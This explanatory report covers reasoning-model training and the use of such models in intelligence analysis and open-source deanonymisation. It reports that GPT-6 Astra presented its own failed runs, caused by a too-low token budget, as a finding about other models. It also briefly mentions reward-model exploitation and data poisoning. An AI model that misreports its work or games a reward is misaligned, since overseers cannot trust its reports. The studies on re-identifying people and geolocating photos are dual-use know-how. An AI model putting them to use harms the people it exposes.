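# National-security uses of advanced reasoning AI and their dual-use risks

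## Reasoning models and the tasks of national security

A reasoning model is an AI system that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. It is a kind of large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Large language models learn from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced an early and influential reasoning model in autumn 2024, and other developers soon followed. States are interested in these models because much of their security work consists of reading, comparing, calculating and planning. A state's enemies can use the same abilities, as can a government that wants to watch its own citizens.

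### How a reasoning model differs from a chatbot

To train an ordinary chatbot to give answers people like, developers start with a model that has learned from text. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the chatbot until the second model rates its answers highly. This produces helpful prose, but people can prefer a wrong answer that reads well. Reasoning models get a further kind of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that software can check the outcome of many reasoning tasks automatically, for instance by running code against a set of tests or verifying a proof. The model can then practise by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, without a person judging each attempt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, considers this an improvement on training by human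 feedback, above all for mathematics and code.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model wrote sixteen attempts and a simple program marked them. A correct answer earned a 1 and a wrong one a 0, as Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, describes the scoring. The training software then compared each attempt with its fifteen siblings:

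advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four of the sixteen attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring a separate reward for correct formatting. Each right attempt therefore gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software then makes the reasoning in the right attempts more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen fail, every attempt's reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

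During this training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of either. However, this first version mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning and remained weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek had to address these problems with further, more conventional training.

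Researchers have debated whether such training adds ability or only helps a model find sooner what it could already have found in many tries. One way to tell is to give the model the same large number of attempts at each problem before and after training, then compare how many problems it solves at least once. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* revisits tests of this type and concludes that the training does extend what a model can solve.

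Longer answers require more inference compute, the computing power used to answer questions rather than to train the model. A user can put it toward a longer chain of reasoning or toward many separate attempts followed by a vote, which raised the DeepSeek model's contest score further, to 86.7%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes inference compute as roughly interchangeable with training compute on hard reasoning problems. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out that many tasks beyond a model at low effort come within its reach once it has enough computing power to think them through. Anyone who tests a rival's model on a small budget may therefore underestimate what a rich state could get from it.

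The last difference is that a reasoning model can act. An agent is a model that works over many steps with tools such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, runs each command the model writes and returns the result as text, and the model then decides on the next step. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026), an article in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, attributes the rise of agents to the combination of larger models, step-by-step reasoning, and software that connects models to other systems. An agent can look up facts it lacks, which a chatbot without tools cannot do, but it can also carry an early mistake through many later steps.

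### The work in question

Intelligence agencies collect intercepts, images, reports from human sources and public material and turn them into judgments that a minister or general can use. Other officials protect networks and secrets by looking for flaws in software, watching for intruders and working out what an outsider could piece together from open sources. Military staffs plan operations and compare courses of action before a commander chooses one. Advisers prepare leaders for crises, sometimes with simulations of how the other side might respond. Defence laboratories study codes, sensors, materials and protection against disease.

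Armed forces have begun to use language models for several of these jobs. Grossman and Goldman list intelligence summaries, threat assessments, warnings and logistics among the American uses of machine learning, and report that in December 2025 the US Secretary of War directed all personnel to use a new platform, GenAI.mil, in their work. That order doesn't show how well the platform performs, and Grossman and Goldman warn that many such projects never get from the laboratory into operations. Earlier lists of military uses deserve even less weight. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, drew theirs largely from conversations with an older chatbot, Microsoft Copilot, whose suggestions changed from one day to the next, though their own trials found it good at summarising military documents.

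Target recognition and autonomous weapons rest on a different technology from reasoning models. Ukrainian drones, for example, carry an image model that takes over from the remote pilot so that the drone doesn't depend on a link that Russian forces can jam. Grossman and Goldman explain that the pilot marks a patch of the picture, such as a tank. In each later frame, the model scores how likely each patch is to be the same object, and another module steers the drone towards the best match. The model only turns pixels into scores and doesn't read reports or weigh alternatives, so evidence about its accuracy is of almost no use in judging a model that drafts a campaign plan. Pruet and colleagues also leave such narrow systems out of their analysis, but note that the boundary is blurring as general models take over specialised functions.

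### Dual use, uplift and the balance between states

A capability is dual-use if it can be used both to protect and to harm. An agent that finds a flaw in a power company's software helps both engineers trying to repair it and intruders trying to get in. Sometimes the two uses are less closely related. Pruet and colleagues give the example of superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance and are extremely sensitive to magnetic disturbances. If AI helped chemists find ones that work at higher temperatures, the civilian benefits would be large, but navies could also build better sensors for detecting the metal hulls of submarines. Several countries' nuclear deterrence depends on keeping their missile submarines hidden. No such breakthrough in superconductors has been confirmed.

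Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they already had. A model that recites a procedure word for word gives little uplift to someone who could have found it with a search engine in ten minutes. To measure uplift, researchers need to give two groups the same task and the same ordinary tools, and give only one group the model. The result will also depend on who is in the groups. Novices may gain the most because they start with the least, or experts may, because only they can tell the model's good suggestions from its bad ones.

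Pruet and colleagues propose three ways that reasoning models could affect the balance between states, based partly on interviews with senior American officials, retired generals and laboratory directors.

**Force and deterrence.** AI may change how easily one state, or a small group, can harm another. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, navies would face a century's worth of advances by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had made its first deployment.

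Computing capacity may come to matter to national power as oil and steel have. One proposal is for analysts to track both a country's "National Inference Compute", the rate at which it can sustain model output of a given quality, and the time it would need to redirect that capacity in an emergency. More computing might bring sudden advantages. Some military moves look attractive for several steps and turn out badly only later, so a side that plans one step further than its opponent can set traps the opponent cannot see.

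A reasoning model might infer a secret from facts that nobody thought to protect. It might also make discoveries inside a data centre, where rival states cannot observe them. A state could therefore become better at uncovering secrets while finding it harder to track what its adversaries know.

These channels are useful for sorting consequences but much less useful for predicting whether they will occur. The paper reports no test of its own on any security task, its authors work for a company that sells the models, and they say that present uncertainty allows incompatible views of the future.

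### What makes a use plausible

Four questions go a long way towards settling whether a model can do a given piece of security work:

1. Can someone check the answer cheaply?
2. Does the model have the data?
3. What does an error cost?
4. Is an adversary trying to fool it?

When answers are easy to check, the checks can supply the reward during training and let people discard bad answers during use. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the past fifteen years that deep learning will solve any problem whose success people can measure, given enough computing power and data. That is a bold extrapolation, but DeepSeek's experience lends it some support. For general questions with no automatic check, *DeepSeek-R1* relied on a model of human preferences. Its engineers used that signal only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked teaching the system to exploit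 flaws in the preference model.

Grossman and Goldman place the most emphasis on the shortage of good data on warfighting, which they consider a fundamental limitation. They argue that models became good at writing code because the internet has a lot of it and it is relatively easy to check. Wars, by contrast, are few and differ from one another, and many of the records are on classified networks that a model can reach only if an agency gives it access.

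Adversaries can corrupt the available data. Grossman and Goldman imagine two sides that both use AI to write intelligence assessments, with one side poisoning the material that the other's model reads. Something similar may already be happening. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, cite an investigation of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. In the year to November 2025, the archive's English-language material from a pro-Kremlin network of sites grew from 37 items to roughly 40,000.

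When a reasoning model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can quickly check every step. The problem statement contains what the model needs to know, and the published literature supplies methods. A failed attempt uses some computing power, but the checker rejects it before anybody relies on it. However, the checker confirms only the statement as written, so a person still has to make sure it is the right statement.

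Suppose a head of government has massed troops on a border, and the neighbouring state wants to know whether this leader means to invade. Nobody can check the answer in time, and even afterwards it may be unclear. If no invasion comes, the leader may have been bluffing or may have changed course when the neighbour mobilised. The decisive facts lie in private conversations or in the leader's head. The leader may not have decided yet, and has every reason to deceive. A missed warning leaves the neighbour unprepared, while a false one may lead it to call up reserves, which the other side could read as preparation for an attack.

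A reasoning model may still be useful in the second case. Pruet and colleagues cite research in which statistical methods and AI drew strong inferences about human behaviour, and they consider it possible, at the extreme, that a model could approximate a closed-door discussion without any leak. Even without that ability, a model can help with smaller tasks that make up the judgment, many of which do better on the four questions. It can collect every speech the leader has given on the dispute, or search for reports that contradict the analyst's favoured view, and the analyst can check each quotation against its source. The case for using a model is much stronger for these tasks than for the judgment as a whole.

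### What practitioners expect

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed people who do national-security work about where AI will help and where it will hurt. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the questionnaire, 87% of whom had served or were serving in the US government.

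| Question | Most frequent answers |
|---|---|
| Functions that could benefit most from AI | Cybersecurity and defence capabilities, 78%; intelligence analysis and early warning, 73%; scientific and military innovation, 34% |
| Threats from AI ranked in the top three | Misuse by adversaries, 72%; automated disinformation, 51%; weaknesses in AI systems' own security, 39%; humans gradually ceding agency to AI, 39% |

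Respondents gave a median estimate of 33% for the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. They disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15% to 75%, and they probably also interpreted the question in different ways. Only 26% put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe with more than ten million deaths by 2050 at one in ten or higher, which suggests that many had something milder in mind when they thought of lost control.

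The sample can't support claims about the profession as a whole. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and referrals from earlier participants, and they acknowledge that this may have over-represented people who already see AI as an important policy issue. All respondents were based in the United States. Having more participants does not correct for bias in who was invited, though the report's foreword presents the number of participants as a guard against bias.

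Even a perfect sample would be weak evidence of what models can do, because the respondents gave opinions and ran no tests. Only 16% named intelligence as a primary area of expertise, and the same share named cybersecurity, yet the group saw the most promise in these two fields. Several respondents also said that their own community overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others. Their answers are better evidence of what American officials are likely to fund and worry about.

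## Turning reports into intelligence assessments

All-source analysis combines everything an agency has collected into one judgment, such as how sarin gas came to kill at least 86 people on 4 April 2017 in Khan Shaykhun, an opposition stronghold in north-western Syria. The American, British, French and German governments concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped the gas deliberately. Syria, Russia and Iran maintained that Syrian aircraft had dropped ordinary bombs and hit a place where insurgents kept or made sarin. An analyst who has to tell a commander which account is right follows much the same steps as for any other question, and a reasoning model can help with each one.

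### From a question to a set of documents

The commander's request may be as broad as "What happened at Khan Shaykhun?" Given some background, a model can break that request into narrower questions, such as which aircraft flew over the town that morning and whether anyone had reported a weapons store there before. An analyst can spot a useless question more easily than a missing one. If the commander instead asks how the Syrian air force carried out the attack, the request already contains an answer, and a model that follows it literally will gather evidence for only one of the two accounts.

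The next step is to find the documents. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) built a trial for German soldiers around this case, using 50 news articles. According to their paper, *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, military analysts usually have only keyword search, which ranks texts by how often the search words occur. All 50 articles contained "Syria" and "poison gas", yet about a third had nothing to do with the attack. Semantic search instead converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and picks out the passages closest to the question. A language model then writes an answer from those passages and links to them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The German tool, deepCOM, could match a question to the right American air strike whether the user spelled the target airfield "Al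 Shayrat" or "Ash Sha'irat".

Such an answer can be wrong in ways the reader won't see. The search may miss the one document that matters, or the model may add a detail that none of the passages contains, an error known as hallucination. Nobody has a good estimate of how often this happens in intelligence work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies, more than twenty of which named hallucination as a concern. Only one study had measured it from end to end in an open-source intelligence system, and it reported a rate of 4% under favourable conditions that other researchers can't reproduce.

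Some of the articles on Khan Shaykhun were in Arabic, Persian, Russian and French. A model translating such articles often shortens them too. If it drops an "according to", the translation presents an accusation as fact, and the analyst loses a clue to where the story came from. Nitzl and colleagues tried different settings for the summaries and found that the model added too much general knowledge from its training. The version they used mostly shortened texts by leaving out parts of sentences, which limits made-up content but can still remove a qualification.

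### Weighing sources and counting each one once

The analyst then asks how each source could know what it reports. A model can read the report and any records of the source's access, motives and past accuracy, then give a grade and explain it. If those records are thin, or an agency withholds them to protect an informant, the model has to judge mostly by how the report is written.

John Borek and Seth Marcotte scored the output of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on a rating scale from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and compared the results with human analysts' work. The office, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, supported the research. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models struggled to describe the quality and credibility of sources, to express uncertainty, and to separate facts from assumptions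 and judgments. They scored highest on analysing alternatives, drawing out implications and arguing clearly. The university's summary gives no sample size, scores or model versions, so the size of these gaps is unclear, and newer versions may have narrowed them. Still, the combination is awkward because a busy reader notices a clear argument sooner than a badly described source.

Even a well-graded source does damage if the analyst counts it twice. Circular reporting occurs when several reports look independent but go back to a single origin. Suppose an analyst puts the odds that insurgents had stored sarin in the town at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A news agency then reports that they had, citing an unnamed officer. The analyst judges such a report three times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

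new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (1 ÷ 4) × 3 = 3 ÷ 4

Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 3 ÷ 7, or about 43%. Now suppose a second outlet copies the story from the first and publishes it in another language. It would have copied the story whether or not it was true, so once the analyst has counted the first report, the second has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability should stay at 43%. An analyst who treats the second report as independent evidence multiplies the odds by three again and gets 9 to 4, or about 69%.

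NATO's intelligence doctrine attaches standard words to ranges of probability, and the mistake soon changes the words a commander reads:

| Copies counted as independent reports | Odds | Probability | NATO term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% | Unlikely |
| One | 3 to 4 | 43% | Even chance |
| Two | 9 to 4 | 69% | Likely |
| Four | 81 to 4 | 95% | Highly likely |

Semantic search makes the error easier to make, since copies of one story all resemble the question and tend to appear together at the top of the results. An AI agent can also help catch it by comparing dates, named officials and shared phrases to trace each report back to its earliest version. But translation and paraphrase remove many of those phrases, and secret reports are harder to trace because two agencies may be paying the same informant without their analysts knowing.

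Models can also create new loops of circular reporting. If an agency files a machine-written summary in a database that another model later searches, the summary may appear to confirm the report it was based on. A review in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, *Language Machines* (2026), raises the concern that analysts built their methods of evaluating sources around human psychology and institutions, so the methods are a poor fit for a mathematical function trained on text. A simple remedy is never to count the model as a source and to grade only the documents its answer draws on.

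### From rival explanations to a finished report

A model can use the list of evidence to propose competing explanations and note how well each item fits each one. An item helps distinguish between explanations only if it is more likely under one than another. Sarin in the victims' blood fits both accounts of Khan Shaykhun, and so do Syrian aircraft over the town, since both sides agreed that the air force had bombed it. Fragments of a bomb designed to carry gas would favour the Western account, while pre-strike photographs of a chemical store would favour the Syrian one. A model can sort hundreds of items this way and suggest what evidence to look for next.

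*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), another article in *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that generative models create many convincing but wrong hypotheses and that analysts may give them too much weight. Gemini's and Copilot's good marks for analysing alternatives don't rule this out, because a report can discuss three alternatives well and still omit the correct one.

Under NATO's rules, a judgment states the probability that the event happened and the analyst's confidence in the evidence. Confidence is high when several kinds of collection point to a clear answer and low when the information is fragmentary or dubious. In the circular-reporting example, the analyst would report an even chance with low confidence. A model can produce both the probability and the confidence level from the weighed evidence, but it will also produce a probability when almost nothing supports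 one. The analyst can guard against this by asking for the starting odds and each likelihood ratio, then challenging them one at a time. Forecasting tests separately check whether such probabilities match events.

The model drafts the assessment in the agency's format from the judgment, the notes and the sources. Its typical error is a sentence that claims slightly more than the cited document supports. Review should catch these errors, and a model can do part of it. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence unit asks how to verify that machine-written summaries meet the US directive on analysis, which requires objectivity, independence from political considerations and traceability to sources. Traceability is the easiest to check because software can compare each sentence with the document it cites, while no comparable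 procedure exists for objectivity.

*AI The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, urged managers to automate parts of the analytic process and singled out review for its heavy human redundancy. Some of that redundancy is useful because a second reader may not share the first one's mistakes, but a second run of the same model is likely to repeat many of the first run's mistakes.

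### Tests of the analysts' tools

The German trial is the most informative published experiment on people using such a tool. Nitzl and colleagues randomly assigned 30 soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence to two groups. After a technical problem removed one person, 14 worked with deepCOM's AI functions and 15 without. Both groups had the same articles and interface, but the group without AI had keyword search and saw the opening words of each paragraph instead of summaries. The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer questions about the attack and 5 minutes to rate how likely various claims were. Seven experienced analysts did the same tasks with no AI and no time limit, and their answers served as the marking key.

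The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average and those without it scored 11.5, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.007). The gain came mainly from questions with short factual answers, such as a number or the name of a group. The two groups did not differ significantly on questions that called for a longer argument. The AI group's probability ratings were also somewhat closer to the experts' (an average deviation of 0.85 against 1.04), but this difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

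Nitzl and colleagues suggest that AI can save time, because the experts took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average and the soldiers took half an hour. That comparison is weak because a timer stopped the soldiers, and both groups answered fewer questions correctly towards the end. The scores also measure agreement with seven experts, who could be wrong about a disputed event. One of the four researchers works for the German AI company Aleph Alpha. The team submitted the paper in December 2024, so the tool is at least two years old, and it was built for searching and summarising. The trial therefore provides decent evidence that AI helps people find facts under time pressure, but very little about whether a current reasoning model could help with the argument of an assessment.

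A more ambitious idea is to let a model search many kinds of data at once. In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) expect models to combine satellite images, phone-location records, social media and documents into a system that answers questions in ordinary language. They also report an uplift study, which they call preliminary. A small first study can show that the idea deserves a proper trial, but it can't support their broader claim that models are on track to automate strategic analysis.

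Much of that data comes as measurements over time, such as a daily count of lorries at a depot. Researchers at the University of Virginia tested how well 13 models could recognise a correct description of such a series, tell descriptions apart and write their own (NSPDI, *Testing Time*, 2025). Popular language-only models did worst. Models trained specifically on time series did better, and models that process images as well as language did best, though they still made mistakes. More time to reason often made the answers more convoluted and less reliable, the opposite of what DeepSeek found on contest mathematics.

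These results date from October 2025 or earlier, and describing a curve is a much narrower task than working out why the lorries came. Still, they suggest that, as a precaution, analysts could give the model a chart as well as the raw numbers, or have an agent calculate the trend in code that an analyst can inspect.

Test design can affect results as much as the choice of model. Palmieri and colleagues contrast two evaluations in cyber intelligence. In one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 91% of multiple-choice questions correctly, against an average of 72% for 30 human experts. The other followed analysts' workflow: sorting incoming material, searching more deeply and writing a report. No model in that test met a standard analysts would accept for report quality or for describing complex attackers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, reports similar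 weaknesses in a system built for the project to follow world events on the social network X. The system was weak at handling adversarial content and at producing analysis.

### Newer models on real research work

Those trials mostly used models that developers have since replaced. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, has tested much newer models on tasks its own staff do. Its reviewers list the requirements for good work on each task, then grade the model's output by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count that as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

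The second round came in November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which makes them poorly suited to reviewing drafts.

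In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An intelligence model could make the same mistake if a radio sensor broke for a week, and report that the enemy had gone quiet.

The trial's results apply only partly to intelligence analysts. Like analysts, Epoch's researchers gather scattered evidence, use several tools and decide what matters, and the models did better on clearly defined work than on open-ended work, as the German soldiers did. But Epoch works largely from open material, its staff don't grade informants, and the subjects of its research rarely try to deceive it, so an intelligence agency might see worse results. Other features of the trial make the models look less useful than they are. Hong and colleagues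 dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the remaining tasks are partly the ones models fail. The trial also judged models on whether they could fully replace an employee, whereas an analyst may be glad of a draft that is four-fifths right if finding the errors takes less time than writing the whole draft.

### What agencies have disclosed

The CIA has gone further in public than most agencies. Ujasusi Blog's *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026) reports that deputy director Michael Ellis disclosed on 9 April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before, one of which produced its first entirely machine-written intelligence report. Particle.news' *CIA to Embed AI Coworkers in Analyst Tools After First Machine-Written Report* adds that the agency plans to put classified assistants into its analysts'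 software over the next few years. The assistants would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, check work against analytic standards and sort incoming data, with people remaining in control. In Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), someone who attended a briefing by Ellis describes a transition to an "AI-native" service.

All three accounts trace back to one official, so by the arithmetic above they count as one source. Ellis is well placed to know what the CIA has built, but has some reason to present it favourably. The disclosure establishes that a machine wrote a report, but not whether the report was accurate or contained anything new to its readers.

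Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, has been less specific. CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, published *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* in 2024. According to its foreword, AI is not new to GCHQ or to the officials who write assessments, and it can give analysts much faster access to far more data. Germany's deepCOM is a demonstrator, and the trial doesn't show that any unit relies on it in daily work.

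### Coverage, speed and the analyst's skill

The main argument for adopting AI quickly is that agencies often collect more than their staff can process. Some reports go unread, and missing a report can do as much harm as misjudging one. A model that reads everything in every language would help even if it made no judgments. Another argument is the fear of falling behind. CIA director John Ratcliffe said "we simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that American intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they notice.

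Other insiders worry about the effect on analysts. Analysts learn a subject partly by reading more about it than they need, and those who see only summaries may never learn to notice when a report is odd. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup* describes analysts passing around fluent, well-structured text that gives them an illusion of understanding. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, argues that systems that reward speed and easily read output can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the harm rarely appears as an immediate error. If so, an agency that tracks only its error rate would notice the harm late.

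*AI and Expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence work as decision-makers delegating their senses and sense-making to a service. On that view, having a model do some of the reading extends an old practice. The comparison is limited, because a minister can ask an analyst to explain a judgment and get an answer based on years of work on the subject. An analyst who has delegated the reading to a model may be unable to give that kind of explanation.

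The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* offers a more practical response. Finished reports normally leave out the hypotheses and biases an analyst considered, because recording them all takes too long. AI tools could keep that record as a searchable log, which would let colleagues audit the reasoning and might teach newcomers more than a polished report does. The log would have to reflect how the analyst reached the judgment. The Virginia researchers found that models struggle to document how they arrive at their conclusions, so a log that a model writes after the fact could read well but be unreliable.

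The experiments provide little evidence about which side is right. The German soldiers who used AI didn't report more confidence than the others, which suggests that AI doesn't make people overconfident straight away. But a half-hour trial can't show how using AI for five years affects someone. An agency could test for longer-term effects by having some analysts work with AI for a year and others without it, then giving both groups the same unfamiliar case to assess without AI.

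## Inferring secrets and identities from open data

An outsider can sometimes work out a classified fact without seeing a classified document. A navy may keep an aircraft carrier's route secret while its press office announces port visits, sailors' families post about homecomings and tracking sites publish ships' coordinates. None of these items looks worth withholding on its own, but C4ISRNET's *Pentagon must do better to safeguard public information, GAO warns* describes how, in theory, they could together reveal the route. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, issued the warning and added in testimony that people's combined digital traces can reveal classified information.

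### How harmless facts add up

Facts about a person combine in a similar way, because each one rules out everybody it doesn't fit. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give about 58,000 combinations. In a postcode area of 10,000 people, about 84% of residents would have a unique combination if birth dates were evenly spread. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic estimate that postcode, birth date and gender single out 87% of Americans. It also cites a study in which four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile-phone records.

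Investigators have long known how to combine such facts, but finding them, often in several languages and formats, took more time than most targets justified. A model can read everything available about everyone on a list, without first guessing which details will matter. Lermen and colleagues conclude that models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, and that the big change is the fall in cost. Personal data is cheap too. *Pentagon Vulnerable to Malicious Use of Publicly Available Info, GAO Finds*, published by the American military officers' association MOAA, reports that a data broker may charge only pennies for someone's information. The buyer can then add online posts and location signals from devices such as fitness trackers.

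### Social and technological secrets

Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets from technological ones. A social secret is a fact about people, such as what a cabinet decided about a war plan, and it stays secret as long as security holds and outsiders can't predict how those people behave. A technological secret is a fact about what nature allows, such as an algorithm or a trick in the physics of a weapon.

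Britain's GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The agency kept the discovery secret for years, but academic researchers meanwhile found the same idea on their own, without any leak or theft, and published it. A good enough model could likewise reach a classified result by solving the problem again, and might also find ways to break the encryption that protects other secrets.

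Anyone can check a rediscovered algorithm by running it, but a model's reconstruction of a cabinet meeting can't be tested that way. A cautious government might therefore get little use from a correct reconstruction, and a reckless one might believe a wrong one. Military habits are easier to observe than cabinet meetings. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations".

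The United States protects some information for 50 or 75 years, and the design details of weapons of mass destruction indefinitely. Pruet and colleagues leave open how much AI will shorten those periods, and governments are unlikely to publish tests on real state secrets. For social secrets, the closest public substitute for such tests is experiments with anonymous accounts and photographs, because the model has to infer a hidden fact from publicly visible material.

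### Linking accounts to people

Researchers judge these experiments by recall, the share of findable people whom the model correctly identifies, and precision, the share of its answers that are right. A model that answers only when its confidence is high will have higher precision and lower recall.

Lermen and colleagues removed names and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. An agent with web search identified 67% of the users at 90% precision, for $1 to $4 each. In another test, models matched 45% of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts in a pool of about 89,000, at 99% precision. An older statistical method matched 0.1%.

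Recall was much lower when there was less evidence. When the only clues were opinions about films and the pool held 9,781 Reddit users, recall at 99% precision was 2.8%. At 90% precision, it ranged from 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments to 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. The Hacker News figures probably overstate the danger to a careful person, since people who link a forum account to a CV aren't trying to hide their identity.

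*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on two famous failures of anonymisation. Given two of a customer's film ratings with errors added, GPT-5 picked the right record from a pool of 1,000 Netflix customers 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for a purpose-built method and 53% for Claude 4.5. A Gemini agent also read 40 anonymous search histories that AOL had released in 2006, all of which contained repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. Without a list of candidates, it identified ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public evidence.

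Ko and colleagues also built artificial cases to test whether models would link records when nobody had asked them to identify anyone. Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 cases. An agency that forbids re-identification would therefore have to check what its AI agents produce as well as what its staff request. A privacy instruction suppressed the linking, but the models then did worse at their assigned task.

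The newest models can sometimes identify a text's author without a search. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of names, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 peer reviews that a machine-learning conference had never made public. It also gave the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. On the public texts, 87% of its answers were right when it stated at least 25% confidence. Giving it a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its accuracy on a sample of the reviews from 55% to 76%.

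Success depended on how much of a person's writing the model had probably been trained on. Fable 5.2 recognised 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by users with none. Extra reasoning helped most with accounts that probably appeared only a little in the training data, where accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 38% at the highest. The method is a serious threat to journalists and exiled dissidents, but not to an intelligence officer who has never published anything. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from an existing model, and rewording a text with AI gave only partial protection.

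### Locating photographs

In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and direct clues to the location. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, placed 26% of them within a kilometre of the right spot and 58% within 25 kilometres, at about 17 cents an image. Broad features such as climate and vegetation mostly pointed to a region, and small local details narrowed down the location.

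In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI models could work out where 500 photographs from California were taken, including selfies and pictures of private homes. With three guesses per photograph, GPT-5 came within about 560 metres on 22% of them. Most of the models did better than a group of 268 people without special training. That comparison doesn't measure uplift, because nobody in the group used a model.

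An agency that chooses a tool for locating photographs by its rank on standard tests may pick the wrong one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where or Who?* that in four of five tests, most pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the specialised systems' reference data, so those systems were partly recognising the photographer. When the researchers made sure that no photographer appeared in both the test and the reference data, PLONK, which had led one of the tests, named the right country for 47% of pictures instead of 74%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model that uses no such reference data, stayed at 66% and took first place. Recognising the photographer can still help an analyst who follows a soldier who posts often, but it doesn't help with the first photograph from a stranger.

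### Protective uses

The best-documented protective use is for armed forces to search for what they themselves reveal. SC Media's *GAO: DoD fails to stop sensitive info leaks online* reports that GAO investigators posed as adversaries and used official press releases and family support groups on social media to identify service members, tie them to units and gather details about their families. GAO also reviewed ten parts of the US Defense Department with security responsibilities. GAO notes in its summary that most had assessed only operations security, the protection of details about plans and activities.

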